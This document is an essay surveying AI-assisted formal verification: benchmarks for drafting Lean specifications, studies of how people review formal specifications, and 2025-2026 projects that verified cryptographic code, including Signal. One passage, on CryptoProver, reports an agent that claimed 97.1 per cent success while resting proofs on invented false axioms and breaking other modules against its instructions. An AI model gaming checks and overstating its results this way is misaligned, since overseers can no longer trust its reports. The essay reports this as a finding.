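The CLEVER benchmark consists of 161 small programming problems, each with a reference specification in Lean. People took 25 minutes on average to write a reference, and colleagues spent another 15 minutes reviewing it. Given only a problem's description, a model has to draft a specification and prove it equivalent to the hidden reference, then write a program and prove that it meets the reference. In 2025 the best system proved 3 of its 161 specifications equivalent to the references, and no system completed more than one problem in the ten minutes allowed.

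Those results tell us little about how well the models draft specifications. Between 71 and 87 per cent of the drafts were at least well-formed Lean, but Thakur and colleagues found that proving a draft equivalent to the reference specification was harder than proving a program correct, so a good draft could fail because proof search was weak. Once proof search improved, the reference specifications turned out to be a problem too.

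Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026), in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, ran three newer agents on the benchmark. The strongest, which used Claude Opus 4.6, proved 59 drafts equivalent to the reference in its first run and argued that the reference was wrong in 66 of the remaining 102 cases. Sosso and colleagues eventually listed 80 references, half of the benchmark, as arguably wrong, and the CLEVER team accepted every one.

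Most of these errors (48 of 80) came from how people expressed their meaning in Lean. Someone who means "if the list isn't empty, the result is its largest element" may write "the list isn't empty, and the result is its largest element". No program can satisfy that for an empty list. Fifteen references contained an error of this form. In another 21, the writer had misread the description.

The agents judged that Claude had produced an acceptable specification for 159 of the 161 problems over several runs. This figure may be too high because the same model drafted and judged the specifications, although Sosso and colleagues inspected its arguments. A more reliable figure comes from the 80 problems with sound references and helper definitions. Claude proved at least one draft equivalent to the reference for 65 of them. In 13 problems, no draft matched a sound reference because the description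 was ambiguous and the drafts followed a different reading from the reference.

An equivalence test can also pass useless specifications. If no program can satisfy either P or Q, the formula above is true, and the two count as equivalent. Claude proved two equivalences of this kind.

Trying to prove programs correct exposed only about half of the bad references. Claude still wrote programs and proved them correct for 34 of the 81 problems with a faulty reference or helper. This happened more often when the error had made the reference weaker. The seL4 proofs compared two detailed descriptions of the same kernel, but a weak specification of a small function contains nothing that conflicts with the program, so the proof doesn't expose the error.

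### Tests as feedback

Several systems now use tests to give feedback to a model drafting a specification, much as a proof checker gives feedback to a prover. *Intent-aligned Formal Specification Synthesis via Traceable Refinement* (Ye, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes VeriSpecGen, which first has a model split the program's description into single requirements. For "find the most frequent element", the requirements are that the list isn't empty, no other element occurs more often, and ties go to a particular element. The model then writes test inputs for each requirement, along with wrong results that the draft should reject. If the draft accepts 2 as the answer for [1, 2], where the tie should go to 1, it has failed a test of the third requirement, and the model repairs only that clause. Once the draft passes all the tests, the model writes more tests designed to break it.

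Revising drafts with both tests and a split into requirements raised Claude Opus 4.5's score on VERINA's specification task from 59.0 to 86.6 per cent. Revising with tests alone raised it to 73.8 per cent, and revising by the model's own judgement, without tests, raised it to 72.2 per cent. For the smaller Qwen3-Coder-30B, both simpler methods lowered the score, while the full method raised it from 29.3 to 50.3 per cent.

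A test needs a correct result, and in these runs a program written by a language model supplied those results, so the specifications still depended indirectly on code. If that program reflects a misreading of the description, the tests push the specification towards the same misreading. VERINA's own tests, which VeriSpecGen was not given, could reveal such a mistake in the final score, but someone specifying a new function wouldn't have such tests.

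*AuXSpec* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) uses tests to train models that write specifications. In Lean, many good specifications can't be run. "An integer is in the result exactly if it is in both lists" covers infinitely many integers, so checking it on even one example may require a proof. AuXSpec pairs each postcondition with an executable version, which here checks only the numbers that appear in the lists. A separate proof shows that the two versions agree on all valid inputs. Hundreds of tests can then be run with little computation. The results serve as a reward in reinforcement learning, together with the verdicts of language models that look for missing requirements and for specifications that merely restate an algorithm.

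Training raised an open model with 27 billion parameters from 4.5 to 65.7 per cent on the team's own 300 test problems, counting one attempt each. Claude Opus 5 scored 57.7 per cent. That comparison may favour the trained model, because its training problems came from the same kind of source and used the same format. VERINA is a fairer test:

| One attempt per problem on VERINA | Description only | Description and test cases |
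|---|---|---|
| AuXSpec, 27 billion parameters | 84.5% | 91.9% |
| AuXSpec, 9 billion parameters | 73.7% | 87.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 77.8% | 86.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42.1% | 85.1% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, before training | 7.2% | 28.8% |

Every model did better when it was given test cases, and GPT-5.6 Sol's score doubled. One likely reason is that the examples show how to treat cases the description leaves open. If so, the person who wrote the tests had already done part of the specification work.

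Specifications that pass the AuXSpec checks can also be wrong. Two members of the team reviewed 100 that had passed and found errors in 10. Comparing the two versions of a postcondition also catches fewer errors than reading does. Attempts to prove that the versions agree exposed errors in 31 of 3,037 generated problems, or 1 per cent. A person who read the 300 test problems found errors in 21, or 7 per cent, and nine of the errors were misunderstandings present in both versions.

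Wang, Yuan and colleagues also compare their method with seven others: CLEVER, VERINA, VeriSpecGen, ATLAS (2025), Coins (2026), Verus-SpecGym (2026) and LeetProof (2026).

| System | Language | What a draft has to match | How |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVER | Lean | an expert's specification | proof |
| VERINA | Lean | an expert's specification | proof, otherwise testing |
| VeriSpecGen | Lean | test cases | proof, otherwise a language model's verdict |
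| Coins | Rocq | test cases | proof and a language model's verdict |
| ATLAS | Dafny | test cases | verifier, then a language model's verdict |
| Verus-SpecGym | Verus | test cases | verifier, otherwise running the specification |
| LeetProof | Lean | test cases | a language model's verdict, then random testing |
| AuXSpec | Lean | test cases | proof that the versions agree, then running one |

### Missing clauses and edge cases

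Drafts can be too weak, too strong or wrong about edge cases. Studies classify these errors differently, so nobody can rank them precisely, but recent results are broadly similar. In the CLEVER audit, nearly all the mistakes in Claude's drafts were about meaning, and most were missing constraints. The errors in the human-written references were mainly in the Lean notation, which Claude handled well.

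Thakur and colleagues show how much missing constraints can weaken a specification, using an example from FVAPPS, an older benchmark with specifications written by a language model. The program must find the least money needed to win every vote in an election where some voters will follow others for free. The specification requires only that the answer not be negative, not exceed the cost of buying every vote, and be 0 in two special cases, so a program that always returns 0 satisfies it.

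Edge cases cause most of the disagreements that aren't plain errors. Sosso and colleagues gave 142 reasons why a draft and a sound reference differed, and 73 of them concerned the boundary of the allowed inputs, such as how to handle an empty list. In the AuXSpec review, all ten errors were about which inputs count as valid. Such problems are to be expected, since people who describe a function tend to think about ordinary inputs.

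In *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions*, Liu, Parthasarathy and Murali (2026) follow one such case through a tool named Monty. A comment on Java's method for inserting an element into a list says that if the index is valid, the list will hold the inserted element at that index afterwards. In a list of three elements, the positions run from 0 to 2, but 3 is also a valid index because elements can be inserted at the end. A draft specification that covers only indices below the old length is too weak, since it would accept a program that loses elements added at the end. Another draft covers the right indices but crashes if the inserted element is null, Java's marker for "no object".

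Monty chooses among such drafts in four steps:

1. A language model writes several candidate assertions.
2. A test generator runs the code to find out which candidates it satisfies.
3. A model translates each candidate back into English, and a comparison with the original sentence, clause by clause, gives it a score.
4. The tool keeps the best candidate that the code satisfies and the best one that it violates, finds a case where they differ, and asks the programmer what should happen there.

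The last step matters because the code may be wrong, and a tool that kept only the assertions the code satisfies would be drafting from the code again. Liu and colleagues tested Monty on 541 tasks from 22 Java classes. With a fairly small model, the share of correct answers rose from 75 to 91.6 per cent on one set of tasks and from 64 to 85 per cent on another. In these tests, however, a program that knew the right answer took the programmer's place, whereas a real programmer may not have decided, for example, what inserting null should do.

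### Are specifications the missing input?

Lahiri argues that they are. Solvers and proof assistants have matured over decades, he says, but they are idle without something to check. His remedy, "intent formalization", means turning what a user wants into checkable statements, at whatever level of effort the program deserves:

- **Tests** state the right result for single inputs, such as [2, 3] for the two lists above.
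- **Code contracts** are assertions that an ordinary program checks each time it runs, like those in nl2postcond.
- **Logical contracts** cover every input, and a verifier has to prove them.
- **Domain-specific languages** are notations for one kind of program, in which the description is complete enough for a tool to generate correct code from it. A system named 3DGen has turned the prose standards for 20 network formats into descriptions of this kind, and from those into verified parsers.

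People can start with the specifications that take the least effort to write. TiCoder, a tool that Lahiri helped develop, looks for inputs on which a model's candidate programs give different results and asks the user which result is right. In a study with 15 professional developers, the share of correct judgements about generated code rose from 40 to 84 per cent with TiCoder.

Lahiri develops such tools and is asking for more investment in them, and he concedes that most of the evidence comes from benchmark problems. He also more or less assumes that the provers will work, although the evidence for automated proof of large programs is still thin. But his argument differs from the usual one in that he thinks models can write specifications and that the main difficulty is finding out whether a specification is right.

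The fourth premise of the usual argument is that AI systems won't cut the cost of specification and review as fast as the cost of proof. This looks doubtful for drafting small contracts. Aristotle proved about 85 per cent of VERINA's statements in December 2025, and VeriSpecGen reached a similar score for specifications in April 2026. The two scores measure different things, and VERINA's tests for specifications may be too lenient, but drafting seems to have lagged behind proof by months rather than years.

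The premise that writing specifications is the remaining work is stronger if that work includes checking that a draft is right. All eight systems in the table score drafts against a reference or tests that somebody had to supply. Ye and colleagues, who built VERINA, object to CLEVER's method on the grounds that a developer who already had a correct reference would simply use it. Tests are easier to supply, and people can write a few for a new function in minutes. But they still have to decide what the function should do with an empty list or a tie, where drafts tend to go wrong.

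In CLEVER, a reference took 25 minutes to write and 15 to review. If a model did all the writing and people reviewed for as long as before, the human time per reference would fall from roughly 40 minutes to 15, a factor of less than three. Half of the references that went through that review were wrong, so 15 minutes was probably too little.

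## Reviewing a specification: what people and tools catch

Somebody has to check whether a specification matches what people wanted, whether a person or a machine wrote it. Specialists verifying a real system presumably take more care than the CLEVER reviewers did, but they miss errors too.

### Errors in verified systems

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three systems that keep data consistent across several computers. IronFleet implements Paxos, Verdi implements Raft, and Chapar is a database that stores values under keys. All three have machine-checked proofs. After more than eight months, the researchers had found 16 bugs:

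| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | 2 | An assertion in a program that uses Chapar can never fail |
| Verification tools | 3 | IronFleet's build tool reports success when the solver has crashed |
| Unverified code between the proved part and the network or disk | 11 | Verdi's server erases its old backup before it has safely written the new one |
| Protocols | 0 | – |

The last row is good evidence for the proofs, since these protocols are notoriously hard to implement. Fonseca and colleagues counted 12 protocol bugs in one year of bug reports for four unverified systems, though those systems are much larger and have far more users.

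Most of the 11 bugs in unverified code came from false assumptions about the world. For example, Chapar's algorithm assumes a reliable network, but its servers sent messages by a method that can lose or duplicate them. One lost message could permanently hide an update from a client. A reviewer could have found this only by comparing the assumption with code outside the proof.

Whether IronFleet's specification contains an error is debatable. A client that gets no answer sends its request again, so the server has to recognize duplicates. IronFleet's server did, but the specification didn't require it to. Fonseca and colleagues disabled duplicate detection by changing seven lines, and the proof still succeeded. They had expected "linearizability", the consistency property IronFleet's developers promised, to cover duplicates. The developers replied that they had known about this and didn't understand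 the term to include it. They added a comment to the code.

Three research prototypes are too few to show how common specification errors are. In *IronSpec*, Goldweber, Yu and colleagues later found ten in six open-source verified systems, with at least one in each. Two were in an Amazon library for encrypting data. The library's code appeared to be correct, but an encryption function that always returned a single zero byte would also have met the specification.

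### How well people read formulas

Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022), in *Little Tricky Logic*, tested people who had already met linear temporal logic. They first had 90 students write and answer questions, then chose the ones that had exposed the most misunderstandings and gave them to three more groups. Participants translated short formulas into English and English sentences into formulas. These are the shares of wrong answers:

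| Group | Reading a formula | Writing a formula |
|---|---|---|
| 57 students, 2021 | 23% | 47% |
| 29 researchers, 2021 | 15% | 28% |
| 11 students, 2022 | 24% | 47% |

Because the questions were chosen to cause mistakes, people would probably do better on typical formulas of the same length. But the formulas in the questions were only about a few coloured lights or the parts of a toy locomotive, so they were much simpler than a real specification.

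The most common writing error was leaving out "always". Without it, "if there is a request, a grant follows" covers only a request in the first cycle. The most common reading error concerned "p until q", which requires q to happen eventually. About half of the 57 students thought that p could continue forever. Someone who read the arbiter's Own grant formula this way would believe it allows an arbiter that never responds.

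People made about half as many errors reading formulas as writing them, which favours having machines draft specifications and people review them. But after putting a formula into English, a reviewer still has to judge whether everything the formula allows is acceptable.

Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, tested that judgement with 62 adults, 13 of whom were familiar with formal methods. Each participant saw 30 starting positions in a game of capture the flag, each with a specification of how the blue team may move. Participants had to decide whether every plan that met the specification would win. They could answer "yes", "no" because some such plan could lose, or "no" because no plan could meet the specification.

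Participants were right 45 per cent of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 20 points. Random guessing would have scored 33 per cent. Half of the specifications were valid, so someone who always answered yes would have scored about 50 per cent.

Participants tended to approve specifications. They were usually right about valid ones and usually wrong about those that allowed a defeat. Siu and colleagues suspect that people look for one winning plan and stop when they find it. A reviewer who does this will approve specifications that are too weak. Siu and colleagues found the same tendency to approve when they reanalysed the data from Greenman and colleagues.

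Participants more familiar with formal methods tended to score higher, but the correlation was weak (0.28), and they were as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. Some specifications appeared as formulas, some as indented English and some as decision trees. Participants tended to prefer the English, but the format made no significant difference to their scores, so the notation was probably not the main difficulty.

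The participants were new to the task, had no tools and had little at stake, so the 45 per cent result does not predict how well engineers would review their own system. It still gives reason to doubt the common claim that people can easily interpret formal specifications. Siu and colleagues found 25 papers that made this claim for temporal logic, and none of the papers had tested it on anyone except their own authors.

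A follow-up, *STL* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024), tested active learning, a standard teaching method, with and without feedback. Average accuracy was 65 per cent, higher than in the first study. Active learning doesn't explain the increase, because the groups taught this way did not differ significantly from the group taught without it.

### Finding clauses that rule nothing out

Tools can find some errors that readers miss. The simplest checks look for parts of a specification that have no effect. A vacuity check, for example, looks for conditions that never arise. For a clause of the form "whenever p, then q", the tool replaces q with "false" and tries the proof again. If the proof still succeeds, p never happens, so the clause is vacuous.

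This would have caught the error in the Dafny tutorial, where the clause about order applied to no position in the array. The proof would still have succeeded with "false" in place of the comparison. Such errors can be expensive. Goldweber and colleagues cite a verified smart contract (a program that handles money on a blockchain) in which the company Notional Finance found a double-spending flaw in January 2022. Part of the contract's specification was vacuous, and people who inspected it by hand had missed this.

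The check does not catch the bad assertion in the Chapar program. In that program, one user uploads a photo and then posts a message about it. Anyone who sees the message should also be able to see the photo. The programmer meant to assert that, if the message says "Uploaded", the photo isn't empty, but wrote that the message isn't empty. The message can say "Uploaded", so the assertion's condition does arise. To find this error, a tool has to check whether any program could make the assertion fail.

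Goldweber and colleagues' tool, IronSpec, also checks whether a function's postconditions mention all of its inputs and results. If the specification of a sort requires only that the result be ascending, the tool gives its most serious warning, because the specification never mentions the input. This check helped find five of the ten errors, including the two in the Amazon library, where the result was a record with many fields and the specification covered only some of them. The check needs no proof or finished program. But it would not flag a specification that requires the result to be ascending and to contain only numbers from the input. That specification mentions both the input and the result, yet it accepts [0, 0, 1] as a sort of [1, 0, 1], which is wrong because the result has an extra 0 and is missing a 1.

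### Altering the specification

When a proof exists, IronSpec can also make small changes to the specification and check whether the program still meets it. Suppose a function should return the larger of x and y, and its specification says by mistake that the result is at least x *or* at least y. One of the tool's changes replaces "or" with "and". The altered specification then goes through three checks:

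1. The tool discards it if it is no stricter than the original anywhere, since the program would obviously meet it. Here it is stricter.
2. The tool discards it if the change has made it vacuous. Here it hasn't.
3. The tool runs the original proof again. It succeeds, because the larger number is at least as large as both.

The program therefore does more than its specification requires, and a person has to decide whether the difference was intended. Here it wasn't, since the original specification would let the function return 3 for the inputs 3 and 8.

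The corrected specification, with "and", is still too weak, because it accepts 100 as the result for 3 and 8. It lacks a clause requiring the result to be x or y. Changing "at least" to "equal to" or "more than" makes the proof fail, so neither change triggers a warning. The method makes existing clauses stricter but can't add new ones.

On three of the real systems, 25 altered specifications survived all the checks. Goldweber and colleagues judged 13 of them to be false alarms, because the developers had good reason to leave the specification loose. Others revealed two of the ten errors. One was in a verified file server, whose specification would have accepted a program that always returns an error. Its developers already knew about the problem and called it subtle.

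The checks on the two largest systems took 80 to 191 minutes for each part of the specification, on a cluster of 21 computers. Understanding each survivor took a person from tens of minutes to several hours. The researchers weren't experts on these systems, so the developers might have been faster.

Fonseca and colleagues had earlier kept the specification and altered the program instead. Their tool disables random pieces of code until it finds a version that still passes the proof. It reproduced the change that removes IronFleet's protection against duplicates after an average of 18 to 8,015 attempts, depending on the function they chose. Altering programs is more laborious than altering specifications, partly because programs are longer.

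### Examples and expected consequences

Reviewers can also check a specification by trying it on particular cases. The seL4 team could do this early on because its executable specification came from a prototype that people could run. If a specification can't run, reviewers can test it by proof instead. For a sorting function, the tester states that [42, 500] is a wrong answer for [42, 1, 500], and the verifier tries to prove that the specification rejects it. If this fails, the tester asks the verifier to prove that the specification accepts the wrong answer. If the specification requires only that the output be in order, this second proof succeeds, and the tester has found an error in the specification.

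Proofs that test a specification on particular cases are much easier than a proof about all inputs. Goldweber and colleagues wrote 70 such proofs for small specifications with deliberate errors, and only 21 needed help from a person, usually a line or two. Together the tests exposed every error, but no single kind of test was enough, because some errors showed up only when the tester listed wrong answers that the specification should reject, and others only when the tester listed right answers that it should accept.

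The same method exposed three errors in the specification of QBFT, a protocol that lets computers agree on the next block of a blockchain even if some of them are malicious. The specification has to state what a malicious computer can do. Goldweber and colleagues tested whether a malicious computer could copy signatures from one kind of message into another, and found that the specification ruled this out, although it is easy in reality. When they changed the specification to allow it, the proof of safety failed.

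The proof had succeeded at first because the first error hid the effects of two others. It later failed because of the second error, which let malicious computers send honest computers' signatures that they had never received. The third left the function that creates new blocks too loosely specified. A reader checking one clause at a time could easily have missed this, because the errors' effects depended on how the clauses worked together.

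Machines can also choose the test cases. Proofs and Intuitions' *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Property-Based Testing for Validating Formal Specifications* reports that random testing flagged about 10 per cent of the human-written specifications in widely used benchmarks as too weak. The people who wrote these specifications had presumably tried to get them right, since other people's scores depend on them.

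People can also prove general consequences that they expect a correct specification to have, rather than checking single cases. IronFleet came with a small application, a counter that goes up by one with each request. Fonseca and colleagues combined the counter's specification with IronFleet's and proved that, after a single request, the counter could have reached any value. That is unacceptable for a counter, so the result exposed the missing protection against duplicate requests more clearly than the clauses themselves did. The seL4 team's confidentiality work was a larger check of this kind, and it showed that the specification left open choices through which secrets could leak. But people can check only the consequences they think of, so a team that had never considered duplicate requests might not have tried to prove anything about them.

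### Letting the tool choose the question

Thinking of the right case is hard, so TiCoder picks cases for the user. Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*, give the example of a function that should accept lowercase letters joined by an underscore. A language model writes several candidate programs and tests, and TiCoder runs every test on every program. It then shows the user the test that divides the programs most evenly. A test's score is

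min(passes, failures) / max(passes, failures)

With ten programs, a five-to-five split scores 1 and a nine-to-one split scores 1/9. An even split is best because either answer eliminates half the programs. Here the test might be whether the function should accept "aa_bb_cc". If the user says no, TiCoder drops every program that accepts it and picks another test. Users can also answer that the case is undefined, which makes it part of a precondition.

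Lahiri reports that developers in the TiCoder study judged code more accurately and found the work less demanding with these questions. A larger experiment replaced the user with a program that had the right answers. After five questions, the share of tasks on which the first suggested program was correct had risen by about 46 percentage points, averaged over four models and two benchmarks. *Interactive Code Generation via Test-Driven User-Intent Formalization* (2022) reports that, in an earlier version of the system, the simulated user approved the first test shown on 61 per cent of tasks in one benchmark and 73 per cent in the other.

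TiCoder relies on the candidates disagreeing. If every program accepts "aa_bb_cc", that test scores 0, and the user will probably never see it.

*Clover* (Sun, Sheng and colleagues, 2023) compares three descriptions of a function: its code, its comment and its contract. Dafny first checks that the code meets the contract. A language model then tries to reconstruct each description from one of the others, and Clover compares the result with the original. It compares code by running it on sample inputs, contracts by proof, and comments with a language model.

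Suppose a function returns the largest number in an array, but its contract requires only that the result be at least as large as every element. If Clover wrote a new contract from the function's comment, it would probably also require the result to be in the array. Clover would then reject the function because the two contracts are not equivalent. In tests with GPT-4 on textbook programs, Clover accepted 87 per cent of the correct examples and none of the deliberately wrong ones. It also found six wrong programs in an existing set of human-written programs.

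Clover requires each description to determine a single result for every input. It would therefore reject contracts that deliberately allow more than one result, such as seL4's rule that the kernel may run any ready thread.

### A mistake that looks normal

All these aids look for a mismatch or an odd gap, so they can't catch a specification that is complete and consistent but describes the wrong thing. For example, if a shop offers free delivery on orders of 50 euros or more, but the condition is written as "more than 50" in the comment, the contract and the code, the aids will find no mismatch.

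No condition is vacuous, since orders above and below 50 euros both occur. The contract mentions both the order total and the fee. It allows exactly one fee for each total, so any stricter version would rule out something the program does and fail IronSpec's checks. Clover would find that the three descriptions agree. Programs written from the comment would all charge 5 euros to deliver an order of exactly 50 euros, so TiCoder would not ask about that case.

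The error shows up only if somebody who knows the shop's rule supplies that case. The shop's manager can say what delivery should cost on an order of 50 euros without reading the contract, and a tool can then check whether the contract matches the manager's answer. A tool could also suggest asking about the boundary, but it can't supply the answer.

### How review grows

The work of reviewing a specification depends on how long it is, how many people have to read it and how often it changes. As a rough example, suppose two people each read the 4,900 lines of seL4's abstract specification at 50 lines an hour. That would take 196 hours in total. The design proof then led to about 300 changes. If each reader spent half an hour on each change, that would add 300 hours, more than the first reading.

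The total is about 500 hours, or three months of one person's work. The reading speed and the time per change are guesses, but the result is close to the four months the team spent writing the specification. Three months is little compared with the 11 person-years spent on proof, but if the proofs took no effort, review would be over 40 per cent of the work on the abstract specification.

Line counts probably understate the work of reviewing large specifications, because clauses interact, as they did in QBFT. A reviewer also has to read the assumptions and the code that connects the verified part to the rest of the system. In the systems Fonseca and colleagues studied, the parts where they found bugs were typically only a few hundred lines, so a team short of time could start there.

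Adding reviewers may not help much if few people can do the job. People who know what the system is for often can't read the formulas, and verification experts may not know the system. Even programmers may disagree about what a specification is for. *Research Report* (2024), an account of introducing verification for smart contracts, describes three views among experienced developers of what a specification is. It warns that these views lead people to write different kinds of specifications, leaving gaps in what is guaranteed.

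Automated proof may also make changes to the specification more frequent, and somebody has to review each one. Saved examples reduce this work because a tool can rerun them after each change. If the manager's answer about the 50-euro order is among them, nobody has to look for that mistake again. But a new clause, such as a surcharge for heavy parcels, needs new examples, and somebody has to decide the right answers.

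## Who did what in the AI-assisted verification projects of 2025 and 2026

Benchmarks usually test proving, specifying or reviewing separately. In 2026 several teams used AI agents to verify software that people already relied on, most of it cryptographic, and these projects required all three. How much they show about the effort of writing specifications depends on whether the team inherited a specification or had to write one.

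### Repairing and redoing existing proofs

Quentin Ochem is chief product officer of AdaCore, which sells tools for SPARK. In *Developing Formally Proven Code with AI* (2026), he describes some memory operations he had verified seven years earlier, including the secure movement of data between buffers. The code was still correct, but its proof no longer worked with newer provers, which make some proofs easier and others harder. He knew how to fix the proof by hand but expected to need several days, and he had put it off for years.

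Ochem gave an agent the code and his original blog post, discussed the general strategy with it and let it work. He calls the approach particularly effective because a SPARK program contains so much context. His code already stated what each operation should do and, in large part, why it was correct, so nobody had to decide how the software should behave. Comparing the old and new files would show whether the agent had changed a specification. This is a vendor's account of one small proof, so it can't show how often such repairs succeed, but it describes maintenance of verified software that involved no specification work.

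A much larger project concerned Curve25519-dalek, a Rust library of cryptographic arithmetic that the messaging app Signal uses. The team that first verified it reported that the work took three members five months. *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (Sun, Fong and colleagues, 2026) describes CryptoProver, a system that produced a new proof in 11.4 hours for $466.99 in model fees. The code did not change, and the proof passed all 2,031 of Verus's checks.

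However, the two figures are for different jobs. CryptoProver started with contracts for the library's public functions, the definitions those contracts use, and a trusted library of mathematical facts and axioms. The agent, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, wrote the intermediate specifications and proofs that connect the code to the contracts.

These intermediate specifications are contracts for helper lemmas and similar statements. They belong with the proof by the test used earlier for invariants, because the proof of a public contract would have failed if the agent had made one too weak. People do have to read the public contracts, the definitions and the trusted library, all of which existed before the 11.4 hours began.

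The original team's 15 person-months presumably include some of that earlier work. If, for example, the team spent three of those months on contracts, definitions and trusted facts, a team starting from nothing with CryptoProver would still need about three person-months, a fifth of the original effort. That would be a large saving, but far smaller than a reduction from five months to half a day.

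Sun and colleagues also tried to keep the agent from copying the earlier proof. They ran it in a sandbox without that proof and rejected any attempt to read source code from the library's version history. If the proof was in the model's training data, neither measure would have prevented the agent from drawing on it.

### Successes that an audit overturned

An early version of CryptoProver had an easier task, because all the specifications were in place and it only had to fill 1,178 gaps where proofs were missing. After 52 hours of runs costing $1,452, the agent reported that 97.1 per cent of the library's proof obligations were settled. Sun and colleagues then had the whole library audited by hand. The audit found 11 cases in which the proof rested on an axiom that the agent had invented, and all but one of those axioms were false. In 5 other cases, the agent had proved its target but broken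 proofs in other modules.

The false axioms made claims about a function's result without requiring that the function had produced it. Suppose the goal is to prove that a function returns the sum of its inputs a and b. An agent could add the axiom that c = a + b for any three numbers a, b and c. This axiom is false, since it implies that 1 + 1 = 7, but the proof follows from it immediately. Verus accepts axioms without proof, so its output looked like success.

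The agent added axioms and broke other modules, although the prompt had told it not to. A mechanical check enforced a third rule, against changing the specification, and that rule held for all 451 rounds. Sun and colleagues therefore added mechanical checks for the other rules. The model's ability was not the main problem, since in fresh sessions it proved corrected versions of all 11 properties for $45.

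Once somebody has built the tools, reviewers need little time to confirm that the statements and assumptions are still the ones people approved. These checks can't show whether people were right to approve them.

### Signal's protocol, down to machine code

Google DeepMind's team had to write its own specification. On 10 November 2026, Kohli and Chaudhuri, in *Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini*, announced that AI agents had verified the core cryptographic protections in Signal. The technical paper, *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026), describes a system with three parts:

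- an agent that writes specifications in Lean under human guidance
- a formal description of AArch64, the machine language of 64-bit Arm processors
- a team of agents that search for proofs on their own, and whose proofs count only if Lean's kernel checks them against the approved specification

Chaudhuri and colleagues applied the system to libsignal, the reference implementation of the Signal protocol. The proofs cover PQXDH, a handshake that gives two people a shared secret, and the Triple Ratchet, which keeps changing the keys during a conversation. The properties they proved include forward secrecy and post-compromise security. Forward secrecy means that someone who steals the current keys can't use them to read earlier messages. Post-compromise security means that the conversation becomes secure again after the thief loses access.

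A specification of such a property also has to state what an attacker can do and which mathematical problems the attacker can't solve. According to Libnanews' *Signal*, the PQXDH handshake is meant to keep messages confidential even against quantum computers, but its mutual authentication still relies on an older kind of assumption. Authentication against a quantum attacker would therefore be too strong a requirement for this protocol, but a specification that considered only today's computers would be too weak for users who worry about somebody storing their messages and decrypting them later.

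The division of labour is fairly clear from Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* and from the passages of the announcement that Schneier quotes in *Formal Verification of the Signal Protocol Using AI* (2026):

1. People set the scope and wrote instructions for the agents.
2. Agents drafted the Lean definitions of processor instructions, registers, memory and system calls.
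3. People and models translated Signal's security goals into formal specifications, and experts reviewed every one.
4. Agents found the proofs, with 1.2 million lines about the protocol and 5.3 million connecting it to the machine code.
5. Agents audited the result and flagged one per cent of the codebase for people to look at again.

Most of the proof text therefore comes from working on machine code. This approach removes the need to trust the compiler that produced the machine code from Signal's source code, but it requires trusting a description of the processor, which agents first drafted. Engineers can test such a description by running the same instructions on a real processor, which they can't do with a security goal.

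### What people had to read

The announcement's "one percent of the codebase" most likely refers to the Lean text rather than Signal's code, because the announcement then says that Lean checks the rest automatically. One percent of 6.5 million lines is 65,000, or 13 times the length of seL4's abstract specification.

Chaudhuri and colleagues also report that the proofs depend on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor description being correct, a figure that matters more for trust. That is only 0.4 per cent of the proof text, so either the agents flagged many other lines too or the one per cent figure is very rough. The 26,000 lines are still more than five times the length of seL4's 4,900-line abstract specification, though the comparison is loose because seL4's specification doesn't describe the hardware.

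At the 50 lines an hour assumed earlier for seL4, reading 65,000 lines once would take 1,300 hours. The paper's nine authors could have worked about 1,440 hours between them in the four weeks if they had done nothing else. They must have read much faster, had help, or had less to read. Faster reading is plausible for the processor description, since definitions of similar instructions tend to look alike.

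### Where the effort went

The team wrote that "the majority of our effort went not into proofs but into specifications", a sentence that Tom's Hardware quotes from the paper. In this finished project, specification became most of the work once agents found the proofs, which directly supports the usual argument.

Specification did not necessarily take longer than before. If all nine authors had worked full time for the four weeks, the project would have taken about eight person-months, with between four and eight of those spent on specification. The seL4 team took four months to write its abstract specification. Both ends of the four-to-eight range are guesses, because some authors may have worked part-time, other people may have helped, and the four weeks may not include building AlphaProof Code. But the estimate suggests that specification became most of the work mainly because the proof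 work shrank.

DeepMind's team also had a head start. Infobae's *Google DeepMind usó IA para verificar matemáticamente la seguridad del cifrado* (2026), relaying a Wired report, says the researchers acknowledged that Signal had already verified smaller parts of the code. That work was part of Signal Shot, a public project that Signal, the Beneficial AI Foundation and Lean's developers launched in April 2026. Cryptographers had also worked out much of what the handshake should guarantee. For example, Braga's *PQXDH in Lean* formalizes the handshake and its security definitions following a 2024 paper.

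The team therefore didn't have to invent the idea of a secure handshake, but it still spent most of its effort on specifications, perhaps partly because existing descriptions left too many details undecided. The researchers call writing specifications against real code "a stress test for the literature", presumably because code has to specify details that a paper can leave out.

### Two old bugs, and what the proofs leave out

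The team tested whether its method could tell good code from bad by putting two real bugs, both fixed long ago, back into an isolated copy of Signal's code. According to ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026), in both cases the system produced a machine-checked proof that the altered version was insecure. That is much better evidence than a failed attempt to prove the code secure, which might only mean that the agents hadn't searched long enough.

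The two bugs also test whether the specification is too weak, but the test is small compared with the AssertLLM2 benchmark, which used 20 bugs for each chip design. The DeepMind researchers also chose known bugs, and a specification is most likely to exclude the mistakes its writers have heard of.

The proofs cover less than the headlines suggested. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) notes that the verified program was a harness, a small program built around the library, and that it handles only one-to-one sessions and messaging. The harness leaves out large parts of libsignal. According to Libnanews, the proofs also include low-level cryptographic components only as contracts and assumptions. Curve25519-dalek is a library of such components, so CryptoProver's result could complement this one. But the two projects used different tools,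 and someone would first have to show that the contracts one team proved are the ones the other assumed.

The proofs also don't cover the rest of the app. If someone added code to Signal that copied messages off the screen, every theorem about the encryption would still be true.

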